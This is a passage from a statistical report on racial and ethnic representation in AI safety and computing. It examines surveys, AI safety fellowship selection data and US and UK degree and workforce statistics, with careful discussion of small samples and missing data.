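These calculations assume random sampling, but AE Studio surveyed volunteers who read LessWrong or heard about the survey from someone who did. If Black researchers were less likely than others to use LessWrong, their true share could be higher than the calculated limit.

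### Pew's survey of AI experts

A much larger survey reported on race but was not specifically about safety. Between August and October 2024, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues surveyed 1,013 experts living in the US for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They drew the experts from authors and speakers at 21 conferences on technical research, business, government and ethics. Participants had to confirm that their work or research related to AI.

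Of the respondents, 50% were Asian, 32% were white, 5% were Hispanic and 2% were Black. The Asian, white and Black groups include only people who gave a single race and were not Hispanic. The remaining 11% includes people who chose another race, chose more than one or didn't answer.

In a sample of this size, 2% is about 20 people and 5% is about 50. Pew therefore did not report the opinions of Black and Hispanic experts separately. With 20 people, the margin of error on a typical opinion question would be around 22 percentage points. Pew also held 30 longer interviews, including seven with Black experts and seven with Hispanic experts. One of the Hispanic experts described a department with no African Americans.

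According to Pew Research Center's *Q&A* about the survey, the researchers expected Black and Hispanic experts to be scarce and chose some events to reach them. These events included meetings of groups such as Black in AI and Latinx in AI, held alongside NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. If this had any effect, it probably raised the Black and Hispanic shares, which were still low.

Pew attributed the shortage of Black and Hispanic respondents to the make-up of the field, but warned that the survey was not designed to measure that make-up. The main problem is the response rate, which was only 12%, even though the researchers found email addresses for 7,933 of the 8,377 potential participants they identified. If Black experts were half as likely as others to respond, their true share of the list would be about 4%. Pew could not correct for such differences by weighting the answers,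 because there is no reliable source on the demographics of AI experts.

The large Asian share partly depends on whom Pew counted. Pew required only that experts live in the US, so it would count a Chinese doctoral student on a temporary visa as Asian, while official degree statistics would not. This may matter a great deal because 40% of the respondents were students, but Pew did not publish their citizenship or visa status.

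The experts also worked for different kinds of employers than many safety researchers do. Two-thirds worked at colleges or universities and 21% at private companies, but only 4% at non-profits and 2% in government. Pew's figures are therefore more informative about the academics whom technical safety teams might hire than about the staff of independent safety charities.

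## What fellowship application records show

A staff page may list few members of a group because few applied, because employers rejected most who applied, or because those hired later left. Application records help distinguish the first two explanations because they include unsuccessful applicants. AI safety fellowships are a good source of these records because they receive hundreds or thousands of applications at a time.

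Fellowship figures by race are hard to find. MATS, which trains people for AI safety work mainly in Berkeley and London, has race data for four cohorts, but its written findings don't give percentages for any group. A newer organisation for Black researchers has published how many people contacted it, which is evidence of interest but not of how other fellowships treat Black applicants.

The Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, publishes much fuller data. It compares the researchers who could apply for its early-career fellowships with those who do and those who win them, according to CRAC's *New Royal Society reports on diversity in early-career awards* (2026). Research the society commissioned in 2021 found that Black and minority ethnic researchers were under-represented among applicants, so at least part of the shortage arose before selection. The Royal Society (2026)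 responded with a new fellowship to help keep researchers from Black and some mixed backgrounds in science.

The 2020 count of staff pages doesn't include applicants, so it can't show whether Open Philanthropy's AI Fellowship was unusually diverse because many people of colour applied or because the selectors chose an unusually large share of those who did.

### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

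MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. In a survey of 123 former fellows, most worked at AI safety organisations, so its choices probably affect who ends up in the field. (The survey was voluntary, and people with successful careers may have been more likely to answer.)

An unsigned working analysis from MATS (2026), dated 10 May, examines five cohorts, numbered 6.0 to 10.0, to help design the next selection round. About 2,200 people applied for cohort 10.0, which started in summer 2026. The selection had three stages:

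1. Applicants described their background and motivation and chose the research tracks that interested them. A large language model removed those who clearly fell below a minimum standard.
2. A language model scored the remaining applications. On the track for empirical research, research skills counted for 50% of the score, technical skills for 35% and soft skills for 15%. About 600 people with the highest scores went on.
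3. These people applied to specific mentors or research groups, who ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 people on a waiting list.

About 5% of all applicants received an offer, compared with about 20% of those who reached the third stage. Roughly 1,600 people were eliminated before the mentors ranked anyone. A racial breakdown of each stage would be much more informative than one overall selection rate, because it could show whether a group's share fell during automated scoring or mentor selection.

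Test scores broken down by race would also be useful. In cohorts 7.0 to 9.0, scores on CodeSignal, a coding test, helped predict who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. If one racial group had lower average scores, the test might have kept out more of its members without giving MATS better fellows. However, the ratings may understate the test's value because they cover only people who got in, many of whom had good scores. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight, but doesn't report scores by race.

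### What MATS reports about race

MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* looks at whether the centralised and partly anonymous review in cohort 10.0 changed outcomes for different demographic groups. It covers cohorts 7.0 to 10.0, because MATS collected no demographic data for 6.0. For race, it covers the six largest groups, leaving out any with fewer than ten applicants in a cohort.

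According to the analysis, the race results are hard to interpret because many of the groups are small and much of the data for cohort 9.0 is missing. Most of the estimates have wide confidence intervals. The results are therefore not good evidence either way on whether MATS selects people of different races at different rates.

MATS's summary, *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, describes the applicant pool as "slowly diversifying" just before a remark about the limits of the race data. The fuller analysis makes clear that the phrase refers to the growing share of women and non-binary applicants, though readers could mistake it for a claim about race.

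The gender figures are more complete, and they give an idea of what the race data could show:

| Cohort | Completed applications | Applicants in the gender figures | Men who passed | Women who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 878 | 517 (59%) | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| 8.0 | 1,454 | 845 (58%) | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| 9.0 | 1,296 | 700 (54%) | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 10.0 | 2,210 | 1,373 (62%) | 8.3% | 7.0% |

"Passed" appears to mean that mentors judged the applicant good enough for a place, though MATS had to use an approximate measure for cohorts 7.0 and 8.0. The third column adds together men, women and non-binary applicants, and it omits between 38% and 46% of completed applications, depending on the cohort. If applicants who leave out their gender or race pass at different rates from those who give both, the published rates will be wrong for the whole pool.

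Women passed at a higher rate than men in two cohorts and at a lower rate in the other two. Across all four cohorts, 8.2% of men and 7.8% of women passed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. MATS could also combine its race data across cohorts to get larger groups, but this would hide any effect of the new selection process, which is what MATS wanted to measure.

The analysis also seems to need checking. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* states in its written summary that the share of applicants whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree has grown, but the table on the same page shows it falling from 44% in cohort 6.0 to 35% in cohort 10.0. The table's percentages for cohort 10.0 add up to only 75%, so about a quarter of that cohort's applicants probably have no recorded education level.

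### Three offers among forty applicants

Suppose that 40 Black people apply to a hypothetical fellowship and three receive offers, a selection rate of 7.5%. Of the other 1,000 applicants, 80 receive offers, or 8%. The two rates are almost equal, but the 95% confidence interval for the Black applicants' rate runs from 2.6% to 19.9%. The result is therefore compatible with Black applicants having anywhere from about a third to more than twice the others' chance of an offer.

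This interval comes from the Wilson method, which also reproduces the intervals that MATS gives for gender. If *p* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of applicants, the limits are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.075 and *n* = 40, the interval is centered on 11.2% and extends 8.6 percentage points either side. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly for small groups and low rates. Here it would give an impossible lower limit of −0.7%.

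If the selectors' bias cut each Black applicant's chance of an offer from 8% to 4%, three or more of the 40 would still receive offers about one time in five, and the unfair process would look fair. If everyone had an 8% chance, only one Black applicant or none would receive an offer about 16% of the time, and the fellowship might look biased when it wasn't.

The fellowship would need about 400 Black applicants to compare with the other 1,000 for an 80% chance of detecting a cut from 8% to 4%. At 40 per cohort, that would take ten cohorts. MATS has race data for four cohorts, and the data for one of them has large gaps.

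Even precise selection rates would not show whether a process is fair, because applicants from different groups may differ in experience. An equal selection rate could conceal bias against the Black applicants if they were better qualified on average. If they had less research experience, a lower rate could arise without any bias in how the selectors judged individuals, although the emphasis on experience might itself be unfair. A good analysis would compare applicants with similar qualifications, which requires even more data.

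### Interest in Black in AI Safety and Ethics

Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE) launched in late 2025 to bring more Black researchers into the field. When it posted an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund about two months later, it had more than 250 people in its Slack community, over 400 interest forms for its fellowship, and over 50 applications from potential mentors. BASE announced on 16 December that fellowship applications were open and received more than 50 within a day.

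BASE hoped to take 20 to 40 fellows in spring 2026 and asked for about $351,000. According to its later appeal, *Creating a Stronger Pipeline into Technical AI Safety Research*, it had raised only about $15,000 over the previous 12 months. The fellowship still went ahead, and the first cohort had at least 20 fellows, since BASE's technical director had taken that many through ARENA, a curriculum in technical AI safety.

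The second cohort was due to run part-time and online from September to December 2026, according to Opportunities for Youth's *BASE Fellows Fall 2026* (2026). The announcement did not give the number of places. BASE also has a separate 12-week ARENA course with 20 participants, and plans a longer one for another 20 from February. Some people may take part in both the fellowship and a course, so adding the numbers together could count them twice.

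Four hundred forms in about two months is good evidence that hundreds of people, presumably most of them Black, are curious about working on AI safety. If 2% of the field's roughly 1,100 researchers were Black, which is only an assumption, there would be about 22 of them, slightly more than a single BASE cohort of 20. BASE aimed for at least 60% of its fellows to move on to jobs, internships or further fellowships. If 60% of one cohort, or 12 fellows, eventually became full-time safety researchers, they would noticeably increase the field's Black share.

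But it is unclear how many of these people live in the US or the UK. The fellowship is open to the Black diaspora worldwide, and BASE holds one weekly reading group at a time that suits American members and another for West and East Africa. An engineer in Lagos who applies shows interest in AI safety in Nigeria, but may never join the American or British field.

The form is also a much weaker sign of commitment than a completed application, and the totals don't show how many people had the skills for research. The 20 fellows and 400 forms therefore don't imply a 5% selection rate. BASE published the numbers while raising money, so it had a reason to choose impressive ones.

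BASE thinks that many of the researchers it has found are outside the existing AI safety network. If so, they may never have applied to a programme like MATS, whose records would then understate how many Black people are interested in the field. In an open letter, BASE's founder, Lawrence Wagner, urges sceptics to look at the last ten fellowship cohorts and see who is missing. Lists of fellows could confirm that few fellows are Black, but only application records could show how many Black people applied.

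### Other fellowships

The Existential Risk Alliance (ERA) published a detailed account of its 2023 summer fellowship, but the account doesn't mention race. The fellowship covered climate change, nuclear weapons and biosecurity as well as AI. ERA received 631 applications from 556 people, and 294 of the applications were for AI governance or technical AI safety. It interviewed 80 applicants and accepted 31, of whom 16 were men, 13 were women and two were non-binary or gave no gender. Ten fellows came from the US and nine from the UK.

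A Cape Town fellowship run by AI Safety South Africa accepted about one in 100 applicants. The ten fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the US and Switzerland, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. The group was unusually international, but we can't determine the fellows' race from their countries.

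Ethnicity figures are also hard to find for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, and for the SPAR, LASR Labs, Pivotal and Horizon programmes. Some of them may collect the data without publishing it. A programme with ten fellows may be unable to publish their race for privacy reasons, but this is less of a problem for applicants. A programme with 556 applicants could publish the shares of the larger groups without identifying anyone, and could combine several years of data to report on the smaller ones.

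## Who studies and works in computing in the United States

In a 2025 survey of computing departments, mostly at research-intensive American universities, Asian students earned more bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science than white students, even excluding students on temporary visas. White people are still the largest group among American doctoral graduates and professors. Black, Hispanic and Native American people earn a small share of the degrees and hold an even smaller share of the professorships.

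These comparisons leave out many of the people who study computing in the country. More than half of new computing doctorates go to people on temporary visas, and most tables don't give their race. In 2024, Asian people made up 22% of the citizens and permanent residents who earned computing doctorates. Those same people made up 8% of all graduates, but neither figure is the Asian share of all graduates, because both leave out Asian graduates on visas.

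### From bachelor's degrees to professorships

The most recent figures come from the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which covers degrees from the academic year 2024–25. University computing departments, rather than their students, fill in the survey each year. Responses came from 141 departments, schools and colleges, eight of them in Canada. Most of the American ones were at research-intensive universities, so the percentages may not hold for American colleges as a whole.

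The table below combines data from the survey's chapters *Bachelor's Programs*, *Master's Programs*, *Doctoral Programs* and *Faculty Demographics*. The racial shares are calculated from the published counts and cover only residents (citizens and permanent residents) whose race their department knew. The last column gives nonresidents as a share of everyone at that stage.

| Computer science, 2025 | White | Asian | Hispanic | Black | Nonresidents |
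|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degrees | 36.2% | 41.9% | 11.8% | 5.2% | 14.0% |
| Master's degrees | 40.6% | 43.8% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 59.9% |
| Doctorates | 57.9% | 30.9% | 4.8% | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Tenured and tenure-track faculty (all computing) | 52.8% | 40.4% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 7.0% |

Black students' share of doctorates is half their share of bachelor's degrees, and Hispanic students' share drops by more than half. Native American students earned only 43 bachelor's degrees, ten master's degrees and one doctorate.

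The rows don't follow the same people, however. Someone who finished a doctorate in 2025 probably got their first degree around 2019, when the student body was different. White people make up a smaller share of current doctoral students than of those who have just finished. Among residents of known race, white students made up 51.5% of those enrolled in a computer science doctorate and 47.4% of those who had just started. Black students made up 5.0% of those enrolled and 5.7% of those who had just started.

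Future graduates may therefore be less white, unless Black and Hispanic students are more likely to drop out. At the bachelor's level, Black students were 8.6% of those enrolled but 5.2% of graduates. Recent growth in Black enrolment or a higher dropout rate among Black students could explain this gap. The survey can't separate the two explanations because it doesn't track individuals.

The doctoral percentages are also based on very few people. Only 14 of the 1,909 computer science doctorates went to residents recorded as Black, and 26 to residents recorded as Hispanic. The departments gave no residency status or race for another 410 graduates, about a fifth of the total. If ten of those were Black residents, that group's count would rise from 14 to 24.

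### Who applies for doctorates

The Taulbee Survey also has figures on applications and offers, which help show where the shortage of Black and Hispanic doctoral students begins. Departments reported the applicant's race for 6,978 domestic applications in 2025. Of these, 44.7% were from Asian applicants, 37.8% from white applicants, 7.2% from Hispanic applicants and 5.2% from Black applicants.

| Domestic doctoral applicants, 2025 | Applications | Offers | Offers per 100 applications |
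|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3,117 | 417 | 13.4 |
| White | 2,637 | 480 | 18.2 |
| Hispanic | 500 | 72 | 14.4 |
| Black | 360 | 68 | 18.9 |

Black applicants received offers at about the same rate as white applicants, which suggests that departments admit few Black students mainly because few apply. Hispanic applicants had a somewhat lower offer rate, and Asian applicants had the lowest.

These rates are rough. Race was missing for 44% of domestic applications and 31% of offers, and some departments may have reported only one of the two. The survey also counts applications, not people, so someone who applies to ten universities appears ten times. Asian applicants would have a lower rate if they applied to more universities or to more selective ones. Discrimination could also lower their rate, but the totals don't include the grades or research experience that would help test for it.

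### Professors

The racial composition of computing faculty differs greatly by rank. Among residents of known race, Asian people held 50.6% of assistant professorships, the most junior rank on the tenure track, and white people held 39.5%. White people held 61.3% of full professorships and Asian people held 34.3%. Black people held 2.6% of assistant professorships and 1.4% of full professorships.

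The Asian share of faculty (40.4%) is higher than the Asian share of resident doctoral graduates (30.9%), partly because people change category. A Chinese citizen on a student visa is counted as a nonresident when she finishes her doctorate, but as Asian if she becomes an assistant professor and gets permanent residency. Nonresidents made up 20.6% of assistant professors whose residency was known, but 2.4% of full professors. Comparing resident graduates with resident faculty therefore makes Asian Americans look more likely than others to become professors, even if they aren't.

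The chapter's tables are a better source for faculty figures than its summary, which puts both the Black and the Hispanic share of all computing faculty at 1.1%. That appears to be the figure for full professors alone. The table for all seven types of post, including teaching staff and postdoctoral researchers, gives 2.2% for Black faculty and 2.8% for Hispanic faculty.

### New doctorates in AI

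The Taulbee Survey's racial tables don't separate AI from the rest of computer science. The Computing Research Association's *Artificial Intelligence & Data Science Programs* reports that only four of 136 departments housed a doctorate specifically in AI. Most people who write a thesis on AI get a computer science degree.

The federal Survey of Earned Doctorates is more useful here because new graduates report their own field, and AI is one of the options. In the 2024 survey, 295 people gave their field as artificial intelligence and 220 as data mining and machine learning, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate*. The agency classifies data mining and machine learning as an interdisciplinary science, not as computing.

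| Doctorates in 2024 | Artificial intelligence | Data mining and machine learning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All graduates | 295 | 220 | 515 |
| Temporary visa holders | 190 | 155 | 345 |
| Citizens and permanent residents | 97 | 58 | 155 |
| of whom white | 58 | 32 | 90 |
| of whom Asian | 25 | 12 | 37 |
| of whom Hispanic | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| of whom Black | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Visa holders earned two-thirds of these doctorates, an even larger share than in computing as a whole. Among the 155 citizens and permanent residents, 58% were white, 24% Asian, 8% Hispanic and 4% (six people) Black. No one was recorded as Native American. The number of new AI researchers is much larger than these figures suggest, because many of the 1,772 graduates who chose "computer science" must also have worked on AI.

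Stanford University's yearly AI Index is another possible source. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) still covers race in its education chapter, but the finding it highlights concerns high school students, whose participation in computer science varies by race and ethnicity, among other things.

### The denominator problem

The Survey of Earned Doctorates counted 2,595 doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024. Of the recipients, 964 were U.S. citizens or permanent residents, 1,498 held temporary visas, and 133 had unknown citizenship. The survey's table by field gives race only for the citizens and permanent residents.

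White graduates make up 55.3% of this group (533 of 964), and official publications usually report this kind of figure. Those 533 graduates are 20.5% of all 2,595 graduates.

| Computing doctorates, 2024 | Graduates | Share of citizens and permanent residents | Share of all graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 533 | 55.3% | 20.5% |
| Asian | 216 | 22.4% | 8.3% |
| Hispanic | 64 | 6.6% | 2.5% |
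| Black | 57 | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| Other, multiracial or not reported | 94 | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Temporary visa holders | 1,498 | – | 57.7% |
| Citizenship unknown | 133 | – | 5.1% |

The last column gives the share of all graduates who were *known* to be white or Asian, so it is a minimum for each group. It doesn't show that 79.5% of graduates were people of colour, because some of the visa holders were white, or that only 8.3% were Asian.

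The true shares depend on the race of the visa holders. As an invented example, if 80% of them were Asian, 10% white, 3% Hispanic and 3% Black, about 1,414 graduates would be Asian, or 54.5% of the total. The white share would be 26.3%, the Hispanic share 4.2% and the Black share 3.9%. The Asian share would then be more than twice the official Asian percentage for citizens and permanent residents, and the white share would be less than half the official white percentage.

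The agency could probably replace such guesses with real figures, because it asks visa holders about their race. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients, by ethnicity, race, and citizenship status*, only 656 of the 19,371 visa holders who earned doctorates across all fields in 2024, about 3%, did not report their ethnicity. A table for computing might have to merge some small groups to protect privacy, but the Asian and white totals would be large enough to publish.

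Other federal sources are less useful. The agency's separate survey of graduate students has race data only for citizens and permanent residents, according to a note from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. The education department collects degree counts from colleges, and the National Center for Education Statistics' *Bachelor's degrees conferred by postsecondary institutions, by race/ethnicity and field of study* lists nonresidents separately from the racial groups. Another of the center's tables of bachelor's degrees includes nonresidents in the counts but not in the percentages, so dividing a group's count by the total gives a different figure from the printed percentage.

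The Taulbee Survey counted 371 white assistant professors in 2025, but three tables in the same chapter give their share as 23.7%, 29.9% and 31.0%. The first table includes everyone, the second leaves out people of unknown residency, and the third also leaves out residents of unknown race. Among residents of known race, the share is 39.5%.

The figures for citizens and permanent residents are better for studying how American schools and universities serve different groups of Americans. The figures for all 2,595 graduates are better for describing whom a lab in San Francisco could hire, since an employer that sponsors visas can recruit any of them.

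### Two patterns behind "non-white"

The term "non-white" combines groups whose representation in computing differs greatly, as a comparison with doctorates in all fields shows. The figures for all fields come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. citizen and permanent resident research doctorate recipients, by major field*, except those in the last two rows, which are calculated from the agency's counts.

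| Citizens and permanent residents with new doctorates, 2024 | Computing | All fields |
|---|---|---|
| White | 55.3% | 63.2% |
| Asian | 22.4% | 11.0% |
| Hispanic | 6.6% | 10.2% |
| Black | 5.9% | 8.1% |
| Native American | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| All people of colour | 39.6% | 33.6% |
| Black, Hispanic and Native American | 12.8% | 18.7% |

Computing has a larger share of people of colour than American doctorates in general because its Asian share is large, but its share of Black, Hispanic and Native American people is smaller. Either figure alone would therefore give a misleading picture of the field's diversity.

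If most visa holders are Asian, including them sharpens the contrast. In the invented example above, people of colour would be a clear majority of computing graduates, but Black and Hispanic people together would still be only 8%.

The Hispanic share of computing doctorates earned by U.S. citizens and permanent residents has grown considerably, from 2 of 175 (1.1%) in 1979 to 38 of 799 (4.8%) in 2019 and 76 of 1,103 (6.9%) in 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. citizen and permanent resident research doctorate recipients, by trend broad field*. This series defines computing slightly more broadly than the other tables, so its 2024 total is higher than their 964.

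The Black share also depends on which fields count as computing. Among citizens and permanent residents who earned doctorates in 2024, Black people made up 4.6% of those in computer science but 8.7% of those in other computing fields, such as information science. Technical AI research draws more heavily on computer science, so the combined figure of 5.9% probably overstates the Black share of graduates with the usual training for it.

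The 4.6% is also well above the 2.6% in the Taulbee Survey. The two surveys cover different years and different sets of universities, and the Taulbee figure leaves out the many graduates whose status the departments didn't report. Black people probably earn between 2% and 5% of the computer science doctorates that go to Americans and permanent residents.

### From universities to the workforce

Most people who earn computing doctorates in the United States take jobs there. Of the 2025 graduates of American departments whose location was known, 1,368 (92.9%) had stayed in the country. The location of another 621 was unknown, but even if all of them had left, about two-thirds of all the graduates would have stayed. Only 1,071 computing graduates were residents or had unknown residency status, so some of the 1,368 who stayed must have been nonresidents.

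Industry hired 61.7% of the graduates whose type of employer was known, and universities hired 32.2%. This is one reason faculty figures are a poor guide to the rest of the workforce. Company figures are a better guide because employers include foreign staff when they count employees by race.

Black and Hispanic people each made up a larger share of Microsoft's US technical staff in 2024 than of resident computer science doctoral graduates in the Taulbee Survey, but the Hispanic share was smaller than among bachelor's graduates. Few of Microsoft's technical staff are likely to have doctorates, and many are not researchers. Pew's survey of AI experts, half of whom were Asian, is probably a better guide to who does research.

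Changes in visa policy could alter the workforce without affecting most of the percentages above. Enrolment in computer science master's degrees fell by about 26% in 2025 at departments that report every year. The Computing Research Association considers tighter student visa rules the most plausible cause, rather than less interest among Americans. If fewer Asian students come from abroad, the Asian share of all graduates will fall, but not the Asian share of graduates who are citizens or permanent residents.

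### Changes to federal data in 2025 and 2026

The federal government was still collecting data on degrees by race in the 2025–26 academic year. The University of Akron's form for the education department required the number of graduates by field, degree level, race and sex. The Survey of Earned Doctorates also published its usual tables by race for 2024.

The doctoral survey's managers planned to switch to the combined race and ethnicity question from the 2024 federal standard for the 2026 and 2027 rounds, and proposed no other change to the questionnaire. The new Middle Eastern category would slightly lower the white share even if the same people earned doctorates, so comparisons between 2024 and later years will need some care.

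The survey of graduate students has a different break in its series, because the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics removed institutions that were no longer eligible after a review in 2024. It published an adjusted column for 2023 that excludes them, and later figures are comparable with that column rather than the original.

For the next few years, it may be harder to find out who works in computing in the United States than who earns computing degrees, because of the end of the EEO-1 form and the Census Bureau's return to the older racial categories.

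## Who studies and works in computing in the United Kingdom

About half of the UK students who start a computer science degree come from ethnic minorities, compared with less than a fifth of the population. The minority share is lower among postgraduates, and lower again among people who work in IT. Representation varies widely between minority groups. Indian people's share of IT jobs is more than twice their share of all jobs, while very few Black Caribbean people start research degrees in technical subjects.

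British student statistics omit the ethnicity of overseas students, much as American tables omit the race of people on temporary visas. Overseas students make up the majority of postgraduate computing students in the UK.

### Computer science and AI students

Universities send student records to the Higher Education Statistics Agency (HESA). EngineeringUK, a charity that promotes engineering careers, has analysed the records of people who started courses in 2023–24. In the table below, the computer science rows come from its *Computer science* (2026) and the AI rows from its *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The last row is from the 2021 census.

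| UK-domiciled entrants, 2023–24 | Asian | Black | Mixed | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, first degree | 27.3% | 13.3% | 5.8% | 3.8% | 49.6% |
| Computer science, postgraduate | 18.1% | 10.5% | 5.6% | 4.1% | 61.9% |
| AI, first degree | 27.2% | 11.6% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 50.6% |
| AI, postgraduate | 22.2% | 8.7% | 7.0% | 3.9% | 58.5% |
| Population of England and Wales, 2021 | 9.3% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 81.7% |

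The Asian and Black shares of new computer science undergraduates were each about three times their shares of the population. White people were underrepresented among undergraduates and, to a lesser extent, among postgraduates.

The AI rows cover far fewer people. 965 students started a first degree in AI, and about 550 of them were from the UK. AI is more popular at postgraduate level, where the number of entrants rose from 1,415 to 4,690 in four years. But as in the US, many future AI researchers take a computer science degree, so the AI rows aren't necessarily a better guide to them.

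More recent admissions data for undergraduates are similar. *Demand for UK computing degrees in 2025*, from BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, put the minority share of new computing undergraduates at 50%, up from 49% the year before and 14 percentage points higher than in other subjects. In 2024, 24% of entrants were Asian, 14% Black and 6% mixed race, according to CEPIS's *Female computing students in UK closed the gap on men in 2024*. The Asian share is a little lower than in the table, perhaps because these figures cover all computing courses, including computer games and animation.

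The census row covers all ages, so a comparison with young people would be fairer. EngineeringUK's *Engineering and Tech in Higher Education* (2026) uses official estimates from 2018, in which 80.7% of people aged 16 to 24 in the UK were white. That is one percentage point below the figure for all ages in England and Wales in 2021 (81.7%). Minority populations are younger on average, so the 2018 estimates probably overstate how white young people are now. They also include Scotland and Northern Ireland, which are whiter than England. But no plausible correction would bring the minority share of young people close to 50%.

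### Different groups, opposite patterns

EngineeringUK also gives figures for narrower ethnic groups, but only for engineering, technology and computing combined:

| UK-domiciled entrants, 2023–24 | First degree | Taught postgraduate | Research postgraduate | Population of England and Wales, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 6.0% | 5.1% | 5.1% | 3.1% |
| Pakistani | 6.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
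| Bangladeshi | 2.9% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Chinese | 1.6% | 2.6% | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| Other Asian | 4.3% | 4.0% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| Black African | 9.1% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| Black Caribbean | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Other Black | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Mixed | 5.7% | 4.5% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| Other | 3.4% | 3.7% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| White | 59.0% | 62.5% | 68.4% | 81.7% |

The Asian total falls from about 21% of first-degree entrants to about 17% of research entrants. Within that total, the Chinese share more than triples, while the Pakistani share drops by more than half and the Bangladeshi share by about three-quarters. There are four times as many Pakistani as Chinese students among those starting first degrees, but only half as many among those starting research degrees.

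The two main Black groups also differ. Black African students have a much larger share of places than of the population at every level, including research. Black Caribbean students' share of places is roughly the same as their population share on first degrees and well below it on research degrees. EngineeringUK calls Black Caribbean students "consistently underrepresented", meaning that their share is lower than in other subjects. On first degrees, for example, they make up 1.2% of entrants in engineering, technology and computing and 1.6% in all other subjects.

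Very few research entrants were Black Caribbean. About 6,215 people started research degrees in these subjects, and just over half came from outside the UK and the EU. If 0.3% of the remainder were Black Caribbean, there would be about nine across the UK. Computing had 30% of the research entrants, so perhaps three of the nine were in computing.

The mix of subjects differs between the columns, which makes them harder to compare. Computing accounts for 54% of the first-degree entrants but only 30% of the research entrants, and it attracts more minority students than engineering does. This might explain some of the change between columns, but not all of it. Even if every Pakistani undergraduate in the table studied computing, and the same proportion of computing students were Pakistani at research level, the Pakistani share of research entrants would be about 3.7%, not 2.5%. Similar changes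 occur in the rest of higher education, where the Pakistani share falls from 5.0% of first-degree entrants to 1.7% of research entrants and the Chinese share rises from 0.8% to 2.4%.

As with the American figures, the columns don't follow the same people over time. The research column includes research-focused master's degrees as well as doctorates.

Degree results may contribute to the differences at research level, since competition for funded doctorates favours people with top marks. In engineering, technology and computing, 44.4% of white graduates got a first, the highest class of degree, compared with 35.2% of Asian graduates and 23.2% of Black graduates. EngineeringUK couldn't publish results for narrower groups, such as Chinese or Pakistani graduates, because the numbers were too small.

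Fifteen months after graduation, Asian and Black graduates in these subjects were more likely than white graduates to be in further study (7.8% and 9.0%, compared with 7.0%). But further study includes master's degrees and professional courses, and most of it may have nothing to do with research.

### The missing overseas students

Universities have to report ethnicity to HESA only for UK-domiciled students, according to the University of Glasgow. Before 2011–12, they reported it for every student whose ethnicity they had recorded.

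HESA determines a student's domicile by where they permanently lived before the course, not by their citizenship (Cuibus, Walsh and Němeček, 2026, *Student migration to the UK*). The ethnicity figures therefore include a Nigerian citizen who grew up in Leeds, as a UK student, but not a white British citizen who grew up in Dubai.

UK students made up 71.1% of entrants to first degrees in computer science, and the 50.2% minority share applies only to them. About 36% of all entrants were UK minority students, 35% were white UK students and 29% were overseas students of unknown ethnicity.

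The gap is much larger for master's students. The British Academy said in evidence to a parliamentary committee that 72% of taught postgraduates in computing were international students in 2021–22. In 2023–24, 52.2% of entrants to research degrees in engineering, technology and computing came from outside the UK and the EU.

Most of the international students missing from the official figures are probably Asian. Among new international students in all subjects in 2024–25, 23% came from India, 23% from China, 8% from Pakistan and only 7% from the EU. If the same was true of computing master's students, and everyone from India, China and Pakistan was Asian, at least 39% of all computing master's students were Asian people from overseas. Adding Asian students from the UK raises the Asian share to about 44%, compared with 18.1% in the official figures for UK postgraduates. White UK students would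 make up only about 17% of all computing master's students. These estimates are rough because they combine figures from different years, and computing may attract students from different countries than other subjects do.

Leaving these people out matters partly because many of them stay in the UK. Cuibus and colleagues report that 41% of people who received their first study visa in 2020 still had permission to live in the UK at the end of 2025. The share was 78% for Nigerians and 58% for Indians, and lower for Chinese students. Some people with permission to stay may have left anyway. Graduates can stay for two years without a sponsoring employer, or three if they have a doctorate. The standard period falls to 18 months in January 2027, which may make it harder for overseas graduates to start out at small organisations that don't sponsor visas.

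UK students also seem to be losing interest in doctorates. Lord Tarassenko told the House of Lords that the proportion of UK computer science graduates doing doctoral study 15 months after graduation had fallen by 39% between 2019 and 2022 (Parallel Parliament, *Computer Science Applications to English Universities*, 2024). If this continues and the number of overseas students does not fall, the official ethnicity figures will cover a shrinking minority of the doctoral students British safety teams could hire.

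### IT specialists

Workforce statistics don't have this gap, because the Labour Force Survey, a large official household survey, asks residents of all nationalities about their ethnicity. BCS's *Ethnicity and IT employment* used the survey to estimate that 416,000 IT specialists, or 21% of the total, were from ethnic minority groups in 2023.

| UK workers, 2023 | IT specialists | All occupations |
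|---|---|---|
| White | 79% | 84% |
| Indian | 9% | 4% |
| Black | 3% | 4% |
| Mixed | 2% | 2% |
| Other groups | 7% | 7% |

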